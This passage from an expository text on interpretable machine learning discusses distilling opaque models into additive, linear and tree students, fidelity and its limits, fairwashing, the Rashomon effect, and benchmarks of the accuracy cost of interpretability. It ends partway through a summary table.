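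### Copying a teacher's scores

Linear and additive models can also serve as students. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, choose the curves that minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(F(x^t) - h_0 - \sum_i h_i(x_i^t)\Big)^2,$$

where $F(x^t)$ is the teacher's score for case $t$. A linear student is the special case in which every $h_i$ is a straight line. If the teacher is a classifier, the student copies the score before the S-shaped function turns it into a probability. Raising that score from 0 to 1 and then to 2 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 and then to 0.88, so equal steps in the score are unequal steps in probability. Contributions that add up in the score would not add up in the probability.

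Their teachers were networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. The students used either boosted trees or smooth curves called splines, with nearly identical results. The table shows the tree-based students without pairs. Lower RMSE and higher AUC are better.

| Data set | Measure | Network | Additive copy | Copy's RMSE against the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | RMSE | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
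| Loan risk scores | RMSE | 1.91 | 2.35 | 1.74 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | AUC | 0.941 | 0.908 | 1.78 |
| Pneumonia deaths | AUC | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.35 |
| FICO credit risk | AUC | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.15 |

The last column measures fidelity, but its units differ between data sets, so its rows can't be compared. On the medical and credit problems in the bottom two rows, the copy predicted outcomes as well as the network did. On bike rentals, the copy's error was more than twice the network's. The results don't include an additive model trained on the true outcomes, so we can't tell from them whether learning from the network helped.

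A teacher that is easier to copy isn't necessarily better. Tan and colleagues also copied small networks with eight hidden units, and fidelity was better than with the large networks on four of the five data sets. But on the loan data, the copy of the small network had an error of 2.82, versus 2.35 for the copy of the large network.

They also checked whether the curves follow the teacher. They added 1 to the recorded number of bike rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, retrained the network and copied it again. The new humidity curve had a bump of the right height in the right place. This is an easy test for an additive student, because the change involved only one feature.

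In a more practical check, Tan and colleagues used a copy to examine a network trained on FICO credit data. Regulations require some features to affect credit scores in only one direction, and the FICO data specify the expected direction for 16 features. The copy's curves showed that the network met 15 of these expectations. The exception was the number of months since the applicant's most recent account was opened. The score rose with this number when it should have fallen. When Tan and colleagues varied the feature in the network's own inputs, the score rose in 70% of cases, which confirmed that the fault was in the network itself.

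### Copying risk scores without access to the model

*Distill-and-Compare* examines risk scores whose owners don't let outsiders query the model. Tan and colleagues needed only a table of people's features, risk scores and later outcomes. They trained one model to reproduce the scores and another of the same type to predict the outcomes. Because both models were additive, they could subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's to see where the scores departed from the outcomes. For COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, the copy assigned women more risk than the outcomes justified.

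The table shows each copy's RMSE against the original score.

| Score and its range | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club loans (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police (0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| New York weapon score (0–5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The last row is the scorecard described earlier. From 126,457 police stops with 40 features, the copy recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The Chicago police say their score uses eight of the 16 features in the data. The copy gave no importance to the other eight, which include race and sex. Curves were clearly better than straight lines only for the Lending Club score.

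No student model copied COMPAS well, not even the random forest, so the additive form is not the problem. Adding 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues suspect that the data lack features that COMPAS uses. The copy of COMPAS and the model of actual reoffending tended to make large errors on the same people, as one would expect if both lacked the same useful information.

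The models trained directly on outcomes were about as accurate as random forests. Without pairs, their AUCs were 0.74 for COMPAS (0.73 for the forests), 0.69 for Lending Club (0.68), 0.95 for Chicago (0.93) and 0.85 for New York (0.87).

### Linear models around a single case

LIME, a widely used explanation method, also fits a linear model to a teacher, but only around one case. It samples points near the case $x^*$, runs the teacher $f$ on each, and chooses the linear model $g$ that minimises

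$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2.$$

As *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains, the weight $\pi(z)$ makes points closer to $x^*$ count for more.

Suppose the teacher computes $x^2$. LIME correctly finds a local slope of about 6 near $x = 3$ and about −6 near $x = -3$. A linear student fitted to evenly spaced points between −5 and 5 has a slope of 0 and misses the effect, while an additive student can learn the whole curve. LIME's weights apply only near the case they explain, and explaining each new case requires new queries to the teacher. LIME therefore can't replace the teacher, and its explanations are post-hoc.

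Combining many local explanations doesn't produce a good copy either. SHAP, another local method, splits each prediction into contributions that add up to it. On the bike data, these sums had an RMSE of 0.37, nearly the same as the network's. When Tan and colleagues averaged the contributions into one curve per feature, the RMSE rose to 1.02, slightly above the 0.98 of the student trained to copy the network.

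### Correlated features and lost interactions

If two columns hold the same measurement, weights of 3 and 0, 1.5 and 1.5, or 10 and −7 give the same predictions. The lasso penalizes the total absolute size of the weights, so it rules out the last pair, whose total is 17 rather than 3, but it penalizes the other two equally. A weight of zero therefore doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, and an explainable boosting machine may show two modest curves for one strong effect. Most features overlap only partly, but their weights can still look strange. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a linear model of apartment prices with a negative weight for the total number of rooms. That weight adjusts for the separate weights on bedrooms and bathrooms, but a buyer might conclude that extra rooms make an apartment cheaper.

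Random variation in the data also affects the curves. Tan and colleagues estimated confidence intervals for them by retraining on many random divisions of the data. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) changes the training to make this uncertainty easier to calculate. One version picks a feature at random in each round and averages the trees instead of adding them up. Neither approach can determine which of two identical features an effect should be attributed to.

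Interactions cause larger errors. Suppose people rent 500 bikes at 8 a.m. and 200 at noon on working days, but 100 at 8 a.m. and 400 at noon on weekends. If all four situations are equally common, the best additive model predicts 350 for both times on working days and 250 for both on weekends, so every prediction is off by 150. Its curve for time of day is flat, although time affects rentals on both kinds of day. The real bike data contain this kind of pattern, with commuter peaks on working days and a midday peak on weekends. When Tan and colleagues added pairwise terms to their student, its error fell from 0.98 to 0.60, still well above the network's 0.38. They also found a three-way interaction with temperature, which pairwise terms can't represent.

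*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) found interactions in about 71% of the explanations in its benchmark. That figure may be too high, because the method also detected interactions in additive models.

Pairs of features make a model harder to read. The 46 features in the pneumonia data allow 1,035 pairs, so a readable model can include only a few. Pairs also leave the curves less well determined, because one can add an amount to the curve for age and subtract it from a grid that includes age without changing any prediction. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2023) compare several additive explanations of the same models in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. They cite work by Lengerich and others in which moving such amounts out of the pairs significantly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement, on hospital data.

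### Do people use a transparent linear model better?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight, and participants saw either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. For all but one apartment, the predictions were the same in every group, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

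In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate on average than people's final estimates. Those estimates were still better than those of people who had no model.

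The test ended with two unusual apartments. The model adds \$350,000 for each bathroom, so in an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms add \$700,000. People who could see the model's weights corrected this inflated price less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 999 people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and transparency no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured the model's influence by how far people moved towards its prediction. Someone who first says \$800,000, sees a prediction of \$1,000,000 and settles on \$900,000 has moved halfway. People moved about equally far with the transparent two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one.

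One explanation is that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment tested this with 800 people by showing some of them a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw the weights again corrected the price less, but the difference was no longer significant among those who were. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors in their own estimates.

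The participants were laypeople working with one kind of model on one task, so experts may behave differently. Tan and colleagues (2023) report that machine learning practitioners could use additive explanations better than other kinds, such as trees, although explanations with interactions tended to be more accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had designed the unusual apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing how much an extra bathroom raised its predicted price. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. The weights thus helped the researchers who examined the model in advance, as the asthma term helped Caruana and colleagues, but did not help people who had to price one apartment at a time.

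## Does a close copy explain the original model?

A student can replace its teacher or be used to explain a teacher that remains in service. Tan and colleagues offered their copy of COMPAS as an explanation, since courts kept using COMPAS.

In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) trained a random forest to diagnose severe depression from an 88-question survey. They then copied it into a tree that uses at most five questions per patient and gives the same diagnosis as the forest about 90% of the time. If a clinic screens patients with the tree, its model is interpretable by construction, and the clinic should judge the tree by how often it matches doctors' diagnoses. If the clinic keeps using the forest, the tree is only a post-hoc explanation.

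### How fidelity limits accuracy

Fidelity and the teacher's accuracy together set limits on the student's accuracy. Let $A$ be the teacher's accuracy, $S$ the student's accuracy and $F$ the fidelity. Let $b$ be the share of inputs on which only the teacher is right, and $d$ the share on which only the student is right. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so

$$b + d = 1 - F, \qquad S = A - b + d.$$

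The student does worst when the teacher is right in every disagreement. Then $d = 0$ and $S = A + F - 1$, provided $A + F$ is at least 1.

The student does best if it is right in as many disagreements as possible, but it can correct only the errors that the teacher makes, so $d$ can't exceed $1 - A$. If $F \ge A$, the student can be right in every disagreement, and $S = A + 1 - F$. If $F < A$, there are more disagreements than teacher errors. The student can correct all the teacher's errors, but it must make $A - F$ new ones, so $S = 1 - (A - F)$. Together, these cases give

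$$A + F - 1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; 1 - |A - F|.$$

These limits also hold with more than two classes. With a 95% accurate teacher and 90% fidelity, the student's accuracy lies between 85% and 95%. At the upper limit, the student is as accurate as the teacher but disagrees with it on ten of every 100 cases, because it corrects all five of the teacher's errors and makes five new ones.

Two accurate models must agree often even if neither is a copy of the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* gives the example of two independently trained models with accuracies of 75% and 95%, which must agree on at least 70% of inputs, so a fidelity of 70% would be no evidence of copying. As a fair baseline, the paper reports how often students trained to copy a second, independently trained teacher agree with the first teacher. In its image experiments, these students often agreed with the first teacher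 nearly as much as students trained to copy it did.

### Rudin's case against explaining by approximation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not explain a model by approximating it when the decisions are important. She claims that a copy can't match the original perfectly, because if it did, people could use the copy and discard the original. If a copy agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. A user who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust any of them, and has no reason to trust the original either. When something goes wrong, the user also has two models to check instead of one.

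Rudin thinks a more important problem is that a copy can give almost the same outputs as the original while using different features. Her example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. Its reporters fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. But COMPAS does not appear to be linear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race. The race term may therefore have made up for curved effects of age that a linear model can't represent. If so, telling a defendant that the score is high "because you are black" would give the wrong reason, even if the linear model reproduced the score.

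Rudin's starting claim has exceptions. For example, Vidal and colleagues made exact copies of tree ensembles, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also describes, but on average these copies were far too large to read. If an exact copy is small enough to read, Rudin's advice to discard the original still makes sense.

Her argument about the 10% of wrong explanations is too pessimistic, because users can often find out where the copy fails. If the original model is still running, they can compare the two outputs for any case. They can also measure fidelity separately for each leaf of a tree, as *ReasonX* (2026) does. Suppose a tree sorts 1,000 cases into three leaves of 500, 300 and 200, and its predictions match the original model's in 98%, 92% and 67% of those cases, respectively. Overall fidelity is 90%, but users can rely on the first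 leaf much more than on the third.

These checks don't answer Rudin's objection about features, because they compare only outputs. To test whether the teacher relies on a feature, people have to change that feature in the teacher's own inputs. Tan and colleagues did this to confirm the fault that a copy had revealed in their credit network.

Rudin accepts that approximations can be useful, but she wants people to call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The name matters little to an auditor looking for faults. But a defendant who wants to know the reason for one decision needs more than a trend, and a copy with 90% fidelity can't provide that reason.

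### Students that could match their teachers but don't

A small tree may disagree with its teacher because it is too small. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* rules out this explanation by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher. With a small network for handwritten digits and enough training images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of new images. With a larger network (ResNet-56) and photographs from 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added synthetic images to the training data. When they copied an ensemble of five such networks into a single network, the best agreement was 86%.

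Most of the problem lay in training. After the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set, the ResNet-56 student matched its teacher on only 95% of the images it had trained on. When they rotated, flipped and recoloured the training images, agreement fell to about 60%. In another experiment, they started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 37.5% of the teacher's weights, the student reached almost full agreement, but with 25% it did not. A perfect copy therefore existed, but training could not reach it from a random start.

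Ordinary decision trees don't learn by gradient descent, so these results don't carry over to them directly. But greedy tree-building can also miss a good solution, so a student tree may not match its teacher even if it has the capacity to.

### Fidelity on other groups and populations

A fidelity score applies only to the inputs used to measure it. Suppose that in a bank's data, everyone with a high income owns a home and nobody else does. The original model approves only homeowners and the copy approves only people with high incomes, so they agree on every applicant and fidelity is 100%. If the bank expands to a city where many people with high incomes rent, the copy will approve those renters and the original will reject them.

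In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) use an abstract version of this example, then test the problem on real data. They copy neural networks using data from one state, school district or county and measure the copies' fidelity in another. The table shows how fidelity changed between the two places for copies made of if-then rules.

| Copy | Reoffending on bail | Graduating on time | Diabetes |
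|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule set | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| One robust rule set | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
| Several robust rule sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

The robust copies were trained to minimise their worst disagreement with the original model under small changes to a few features. A single robust rule set lost little fidelity in the new place, but its fidelity was lower to begin with. Several rule sets, each for a different part of the data, had the highest fidelity in both places but left more rules to read.

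In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a similar drop for linear copies of a network that predicts house prices in California. He measured fidelity as the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the copy reproduces. This was about 0.65 for areas with middle incomes, which provided the training data, but only 0.29 for the poorest tenth. It was again about 0.65 for the richest tenth, even though the network had become unreliable there and predicted prices less accurately than the copy did.

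A copy can also match its original model closely and still predict poorly. In a test on medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's linear copy reproduced 0.92 of the variation in the network's outputs. On the same scale, the network scored 0.87 against the actual costs, a linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78, and the copy scored 0.67. The copy can do worse than both because its deviations from the network can add to the network's own errors. The tests cover only one kind of copy on small problems, but they show why a copy meant to replace the original model should be compared with a simple model trained on the original data.

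Average fidelity can also hide large differences between groups. If fidelity is 92% for 900 people in a majority group and 72% for 100 people in a minority, the overall figure is still 90%. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in data on income, law exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They tested methods that copy the whole model and others that copy it only around a single case. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7% on average, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the overall figure. Giving more weight to poorly copied groups during training reduced the gaps but did not remove them.

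Rare outcomes cause a similar problem. If a teacher labels 5% of patients as high risk, a student that labels every patient low risk has 95% fidelity but misses every high-risk label. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes measuring fidelity separately for each class in such cases.

### Different copies of the same teacher

A copy's structure depends partly on the randomly generated inputs used to train it. In *Approximation Trees*, the researchers trained one random forest on each of eight data sets, then made 100 tree copies of each forest, changing only the generated inputs. When they generated nine times as many inputs as there were training cases, all 100 trees were different on five of the data sets. On the other three, there were between 70 and 99 different trees.

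They then used a statistical test at each node to check whether the best question would probably still be the best with new inputs. If not, they generated more inputs, up to 500,000 per node. This reduced the number of different trees to between 4 and 41. The most common tree appeared 86 times out of 100 for the depression survey but only 13 times for a data set about cars. These counts may exaggerate the differences, because two trees count as different even if their questions differ only slightly in their thresholds.

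The more stable trees agreed with the forests about as often as the others did, so we can't use fidelity to decide which copy to believe. This hardly matters if a clinic replaces the forest with one of these trees, because the chosen tree still determines the result. But if the tree is meant to explain the forest, a question that appears in only a few of the copies reflects the random sample more than the forest. The experiments also kept each forest fixed, and retraining a forest on new patients could lead to yet another tree.

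### Misleading copies of biased models

A copy can make a biased model look fairer than it is, even when no one intends to deceive. Suppose a model labels 50% of one group and 30% of another as high risk, a gap of 20 percentage points. A copy labels 43% and 33%, a gap of 10 points. If the groups are equal in size and the copy changes no more labels than necessary, its fidelity is 95%. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the difference between the two gaps equals the difference between the copy's average errors in the two groups, which here are −7 and +3 points. A copy that was 5 points too low for both groups would show the gap correctly.

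Someone may also choose a copy because it hides the original model's bias. *Fairwashing* (2019) names this practice and shows on real data that it is feasible. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even a copy with perfect fidelity can leave out a feature that the original model uses, if other features carry the same information. In a small study with law students, they used a bail model that relied on race and gender. Few students who saw the model itself trusted it, but most who saw a high-fidelity copy without these two features trusted the model.

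Testing the copy on new people may not expose the problem. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading copies could also rationalise decisions about people whose data were not used to build the copies. They propose calculating how much the apparent unfairness varies among all high-fidelity copies. If some of these copies show a large gap between groups and others show almost none, a single copy is poor evidence that the model is fair. Auditors who can query the model don't need a copy to check this, because they can measure the gap in the model's own outputs.

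### What a report on a student should state

Anyone who publishes a student model should state:

- **Its purpose.** If it replaces the teacher, readers need its accuracy on the true labels, next to that of the teacher and of an equally small model fitted directly to the data.
- **The test inputs.** Readers need to know how many there were, which population they came from, and whether they were real or generated. None should come from the data used to train the student.
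- **The measure of agreement.** Matching labels, close probabilities and correlated scores are different standards. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* compares whole answers, by their shared wording and by how similar their meaning is.
- **Fidelity in detail.** This means separate figures for each class, each leaf or rule, and each group of people that the decisions affect.
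- **A baseline.** An independently trained model of similar accuracy shows how much agreement to expect without copying.
- **Stability.** Readers need to know how many times the developers repeated the copying and which questions or weights stayed the same.
- **Tests on the teacher.** For every claim that the teacher uses or ignores a feature, the report should say whether anyone changed that feature in the teacher's inputs and what happened.

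## How much accuracy does interpretability cost?

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy an interpretable model usually loses compared with an unconstrained one. Leo Breiman, who helped create CART and invented random forests, wrote in a 2001 paper that simplicity and accuracy conflict, which he called the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that there is no such conflict for most noisy tabular datasets, because they allow many good models, some of which are likely to be simple.

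### Why a constraint should cost accuracy

If every model in a simple class $\mathcal{F}_1$ also belongs to a larger class $\mathcal{F}_2$, then

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_2} L(f) \;\le\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} L(f),$$

where $L(f)$ is the expected error on new cases. For example, every tree with at most eight leaves is also a tree with at most 100 leaves, so the best tree in the larger class can't be worse than the best in the smaller one.

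Training doesn't necessarily find the best model in a class, however, because it works from a finite sample. A larger class offers more ways to fit chance patterns in that sample, which is why pruning sometimes raises accuracy. This disadvantage shrinks as the data grow, while the gap between the best model in each class stays the same. Suppose the best simple model has an error rate of 15% and the best complex one 14%. With 500 training cases, the simple model that training finds might be one point worse than the best and the complex model four points worse, so the simple model has the lower error rate, 16% against 18%. With 50,000 cases, the differences might be 0.1 and 0.4 points, and the complex model has the lower error rate, 14.4% against 15.1%.

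Breiman also argued from experience, giving decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction, and observing that linear regression is usually less accurate than neural networks. We expect the largest losses in accuracy where a simple class of models can't express the real pattern. For example, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worse when effects depend on combinations of many features.

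### From many good models to a simple one

Rudin's reply relies on another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often have almost the same error (the Rashomon effect). *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) studies the Rashomon set, which contains the near-best models of a class and can be defined for any kind of model, not just trees. It measures the set's size by the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in the class that belong to the set.

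In the simplest version of the argument, the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. Suppose a class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are nearly as good as the best. If 526 of the models are simple, the chance that none of those is that good is about $0.99^{526}$, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the class were that good, Semenova and colleagues calculate, it would take 5,156 simple models to make the chance similarly small. They acknowledge that this is artificial, because simple models are not a random sample. Short trees, for example, might all miss a pattern that most good models capture.

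Their more realistic version treats models as points, where the distance between two points measures how much the models' outputs differ. It has three steps:

1. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball, meaning a good model together with every model within some distance $\delta$ of it.
2. Every good complex model has a simple model within the distance $\delta$.
3. The simple neighbour of the model at the centre therefore lies inside the ball, so it is also good. If the set contains several separate balls, there are several good simple models.

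The argument also holds only if the loss is smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar losses. The error rate is not smooth, because changing a predicted probability from 0.49 to 0.51 can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

The second step is the crucial assumption. It fails for the exclusive-or pattern if "simple" means linear, because no linear model comes close to the correct answers, however many good trees there are. A large Rashomon set doesn't remove the need for this assumption but makes it easier to meet, because a simple model can be farther from the centre of a larger ball and still count as good.

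Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as simple. Rudin includes optimised trees and additive models with curves, and she thinks Breiman had only linear models and CART trees in mind. For example, she thinks a model of reoffending should let risk fall with age and then level off, which an additive model with curves can do but a linear model can't.

Nobody can check the argument's conditions directly for most kinds of model. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms as an indirect test. If the algorithms all perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and the harder search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. The researchers also varied the complexity of trees and polynomials on 52 public data sets. On every one, the training error first fell as the model class grew, then levelled off while the Rashomon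 ratio shrank. The complexity at which the error levelled off was often a good choice.

Rudin also cites her work on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, which began in 2007. Boosting and other complex methods did no better there than logistic regression. Engineers could read the logistic models, and their comments helped her team correct the data. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac reported a similar result in a published comment on Breiman's paper. His additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered this an exception, while Rudin considers it typical. Two cases are too few to show which of them is right, but they do show that a more complex model is not always more accurate.

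### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why large Rashomon sets might be common in medicine, lending and criminal justice. Outcomes in these fields are partly random, so two people with identical records may differ in whether they reoffend. This randomness makes a model's measured error more variable, which widens the gap between training and test performance. An analyst who sees this gap in cross-validation switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of models are nearly as good as the best.

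Some arithmetic shows the effect. If each label has a probability $\rho$ of being flipped, a model with error rate $e$ has a measured error rate of

$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, models with error rates of 5% and 10% have measured rates of 23% and 26%, so the gap between them shrinks from five percentage points to three. On 500 test cases, the standard error of the first model's measured rate also rises from about 1.0 to 1.9 points. This makes the two models harder to tell apart, and more models fall within any fixed margin of the best.

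Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real data sets and found that cross-validation then selected shallower CART trees. On 19 data sets, they found that simpler classes had larger Rashomon ratios. However, noise doesn't eliminate the better model's advantage, and an analyst with enough data could still detect the three-point gap.

Noise is one source of large Rashomon sets. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), they also tend to arise when the classes are far apart, which leaves room for many different boundaries between them.

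Rudin limits her claim to problems with noisy outcomes. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so its label isn't noisy. She accepts that complex neural networks dominate in images and language.

### Rankings among interpretable models

Billa and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest comparison of interpretable models. They used 137 real data sets with numerical outcomes (regression) and 79 with two classes (classification). They tested nine methods on the first group and seven on the second, and count these as 16 methods, although four appear in both groups. They tuned every method on each data set but kept the models small, for example by limiting greedy trees to a depth of six.

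In regression, explainable boosting machines ranked first, although their scores were not significantly better than those of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula such as $y = 2x_1/x_2 + 3$. Polynomial models with a lasso penalty and additive models built from neural networks also did well. Decision trees, nearest neighbours and linear models ranked last. Linear regression with a lasso penalty used fewer features than ordinary linear regression without a significant loss of accuracy.

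Symbolic regression became less accurate relative to the other methods as the number of training cases grew, and giving it more time did not help. Its formulas stayed very short, and Billa and colleagues suspect that the bias toward short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. Breiman's side would predict this kind of accuracy gap on large data sets.

In classification, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, did poorly, but the other methods overlapped in performance and could hardly be ranked. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict a data set's difficulty from properties such as its size and how much the classes overlap. These properties explained 64% of the variation in average scores for regression but only 28% for classification, so someone with a new classification problem has to try several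 methods.

Methods that search for sparse models took longer to train. GOSDT, the optimal-tree program, took about 100 times as long as the greedy algorithm. Its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate, unlike the optimal trees in van der Linden and colleagues' experiments.

None of these results measures how much less accurate interpretable models are than opaque ones, because the benchmark includes no opaque models. Its ranking would be the same even if a large ensemble scored ten points higher than every method in it.

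### The gap to opaque models on tables

*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, ranks both linear and opaque models by Elo score, a system also used in chess. A method with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of comparisons (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The benchmark also reports "improvability", the percentage by which a method's error would have to fall to match the best method on each data set.

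| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural networks, tuned and combined) | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees, tuned) | 1,475 | 7.8% |
| Linear model (tuned) | 882 | 31.4% |

By these scores, CatBoost should beat the linear model in about 97% of comparisons. If a linear model has an AUC of 0.90, counting the missing 0.10 as error, the typical 31.4% reduction in error would raise its AUC to about 0.93. Opaque models have since improved. In *TabAbax* (2026), which compares 99 methods on TabArena's 51 data sets, a newer model, Kumo-Tabular, wins 94.6% of its comparisons.

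These figures support Breiman on linear models, but they don't test the additive models and optimised trees that Rudin defends. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) come closer in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 data sets, using 68,500 training runs to tune and test them. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This leaves open the possibility that an additive model matches the best opaque model on some data sets but is less accurate on average.

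*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older study by Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on public data sets. Whether the difference matters depends on the decision. A lender with a million customers may care about an improvement too small for a clinic with 200 patients to measure.

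### KernelICL: predictions as weighted averages

The best opaque models for tables now include transformers that their developers train in advance on millions of artificial tables. One of them, TabICL, takes a whole training table and a new case as input and predicts the new case's label without further training. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, keep most of this network but replace its final layers with a weighted average of the training labels $y_i$:

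$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(-\gamma \lVert h(x) - h(x_i) \rVert^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\gamma \lVert h(x) - h(x_j) \rVert^2)}.$$

The network turns each case into a list of 512 numbers, $h(x)$, and training cases with similar lists get more weight. If two ill patients have weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and a healthy patient has a weight of 0.1, the predicted probability of illness is 0.9. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance between lists grows. Another version gives equal weight to the $k$ nearest training cases and none to the rest.

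Miftachov and colleagues tested this method, KernelICL, on 55 two-class data sets. The last column of the table shows how widely the weights spread, where 10% is equivalent to sharing the weight equally among a tenth of the training cases.

| Model | Accuracy | Spread of weights |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, average of 32 runs | 83.33% | – |
| TabICL, single run | 83.05% | – |
| TabICL with the same extra training as KernelICL | 82.91% | – |
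| KernelICL, weights by distance | 82.87% | 28.63% |
| KernelICL, tuned number of neighbours | 82.79% | 11.89% |
| KernelICL, five neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |

The model in the third row is the fairest comparison because it differs from KernelICL only in its final layers. The weighted average loses 0.04 points compared with that model and about half a point compared with the full version of TabICL, which averages 32 runs.

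Miftachov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the main KernelICL versions and TabICL. But their test is not very sensitive. By the same standard, the distance-weighted version is not significantly better than CatBoost, which was 1.4 points less accurate.

The accurate versions of KernelICL are hard to inspect because a person has to check so many cases. With 10,000 training cases, a spread of 28.63% is equivalent to almost 2,900 equally weighted cases. A doctor could look at five similar patients, but limiting the model to five neighbours makes it 1.6 points less accurate than the version with opaque final layers.

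Even five neighbours show only which cases determined the answer, not why the network treats them as similar. The network learns to compute its lists of numbers using the training labels, so two patients may be close because it has already classified both as ill. In that case, most of the computation happens before the step a person can read. A similar objection applies to ProtoPNet's matches.

Miftachov and colleagues examined this similarity on a diabetes data set. Compared with ordinary nearest neighbours, KernelICL's neighbours matched more closely on glucose and body mass index, which are major risk factors, and less closely on insulin and skin thickness. This result is reassuring, but it comes from a post-hoc analysis of one data set with 154 test cases.

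### Costs for tables, images and language

The table gives one result for each of the main methods. Costs are in percentage points, or hundredths of AUC for the additive copy.

| Data | Method and test | Unconstrained | Interpretable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Cost-complexity pruning, 25 data sets | 78.5% | 77.8% | 0.7 |
| Tables | Vidal and colleagues' pruned copy of a small forest | 80.4% | 80.3% | 0.1 |
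| Tables | GENESIM's single tree, compared with XGBoost | 86.0% | 82.6% | 3.4 |
| Tables | Additive copy of a network, telescope signals | 0.941 | 0.908 | 3.3 |
| Tables | KernelICL, weights by distance | 82.91% | 82.87% | 0.04 |
| Images | Soft decision tree, handwritten digits | 99.21% | 96.76% | 2.5 |
| Images | Sparse final layer, ImageNet | 74.0% | 72.2% | 1.8 |
| Images | Part filters in VGG-16, one kind of animal at a time | 98.66% | 95.39% | 3.3 |
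| Images | Class-specific filters, ImageNet | 69.76% | 67.84% | 1.9 |
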